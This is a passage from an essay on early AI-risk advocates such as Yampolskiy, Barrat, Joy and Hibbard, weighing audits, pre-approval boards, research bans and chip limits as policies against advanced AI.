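In November 2026, Amodei outlined a law that included audits and outside evaluators. It is closer to what Yampolskiy wanted in 2012 than a university committee is, because it would apply to the companies that build the most advanced AI.

Audits alone would leave out the most important part of his proposal, a board that would have read a plan before the work began and could have refused permission. An auditor normally checks whether a company follows its own procedures, and a company that chooses its own auditor can replace one it finds too strict. Amodei's plan also includes the power to refuse permission, but gives it to the government rather than a panel of experts.

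Auditors may nonetheless succeed where a board would have failed. The AlexNet example suggests that experts in 2012 could not have identified the research that led towards AGI. Auditors do not need to predict the future of a whole field, because they can examine a particular system, its security and the tests it has been through. If Yampolskiy is right that systems have become dangerous during testing, auditors will also have to examine those tests before they start, which is closer to the job he gave his board.

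### Right early, and whether a ban would have helped

Evan Dawson, who hosted Barrat on WXXI, said that people called Barrat an alarmist in 2014 and that he now looks "absolutely prescient". The advocates' record looks good next to that of many experts. Zweibelson cites a survey, which he dates to 2014, in which 41% of experts said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Brown and Duguid, arguing against Joy, had quoted specialists who gave robots no chance of ever displacing people.

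Six of the twelve forecasts and proposals in the table have held up and three have failed. This score is limited evidence of foresight, because it depends on which claims the table includes, and some developments, such as faster computers and rivalry between great powers, were easy to predict. More importantly, the six do not include the claim that mattered most to these writers, that superhuman machines would destroy or replace humanity. No such machine exists, so that claim is as open as it was in 2000.

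Some researchers think the early advocates' case is as weak now as it was before 2015. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) call talk of an imminent AGI apocalypse spurious. They consider the reckless expansion of data centres in the race for AGI a bigger threat. If they are right, Joy and Barrat were wrong about the main danger, but McKibben's current proposal to pause data centre construction may be good policy even if superintelligence never arrives.

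Even if the danger is real, it does not follow that governments should have banned AGI research in 2005. By Barrat's own account, nobody had built an AGI by May 2026, so a ban would have prevented no disaster in its first twenty years. Its benefit would be to delay whatever comes next. But officials in 2005 would have had to decide what to forbid, and they would probably have watched the wrong people, because neural networks were out of fashion and the groups that openly wanted to build AGI were small and did not produce today's systems.

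A ban on research alone might also have made matters worse later. Chips would have kept improving for games, films and weather forecasts. If the ban had collapsed in 2026, researchers would have started again with hardware thousands of times better than they had in 2005, and years of gradual progress might have happened in months. Limits on chips would have avoided this, but everyone who used a computer would have been worse off.

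The critics of a ban have had a mixed record too. Drexler and Yudkowsky both worried that a lone hacker in a basement might build an AI whatever governments did. So far the most capable systems have come from companies with vast numbers of chips, and Yampolskiy observes that only the United States and China can train them. This concentration might not last, since the cost of a given level of ability keeps falling. But for at least several years there have been only a few places to inspect, which would have made a treaty more enforceable than its critics expected, though neither they nor the advocates could have known that in 2005.

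The better complaint is that almost nobody prepared. In 2005, it would have cost very little to study how inspectors might count chips, what a treaty should say, or which events should bring it into force, and the work would have been useful even to people who opposed a ban. No computer reached Hibbard's limit until 2008, so a law that only required owners to register such machines would at first have burdened nobody. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to support developing tools for slowing down. Hibbard had sketched such tools 23 years earlier.
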